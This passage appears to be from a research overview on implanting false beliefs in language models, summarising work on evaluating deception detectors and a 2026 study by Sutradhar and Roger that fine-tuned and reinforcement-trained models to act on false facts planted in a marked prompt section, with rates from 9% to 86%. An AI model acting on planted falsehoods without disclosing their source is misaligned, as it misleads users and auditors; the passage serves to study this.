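*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that deciding whether fine-tuning implanted a belief is as hard as deciding what any model believes. The model may be playing a role, or its belief may depend on the context. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. Some of their apparent belief in that fact may therefore be general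 credulity, which an auditor could check by asking about unrelated falsehoods.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They counted how often it acted on an unfamiliar false fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions, this share was 9% for the original model and 86% after training on about 10,000 other facts. They then added reinforcement learning that rewarded almost exactly this behavior. The share rose further on most tests, but they acknowledge that this made it less reliable evidence of belief. When a user pushed back, the model still abandoned the facts more readily than models fine-tuned on each fact separately.
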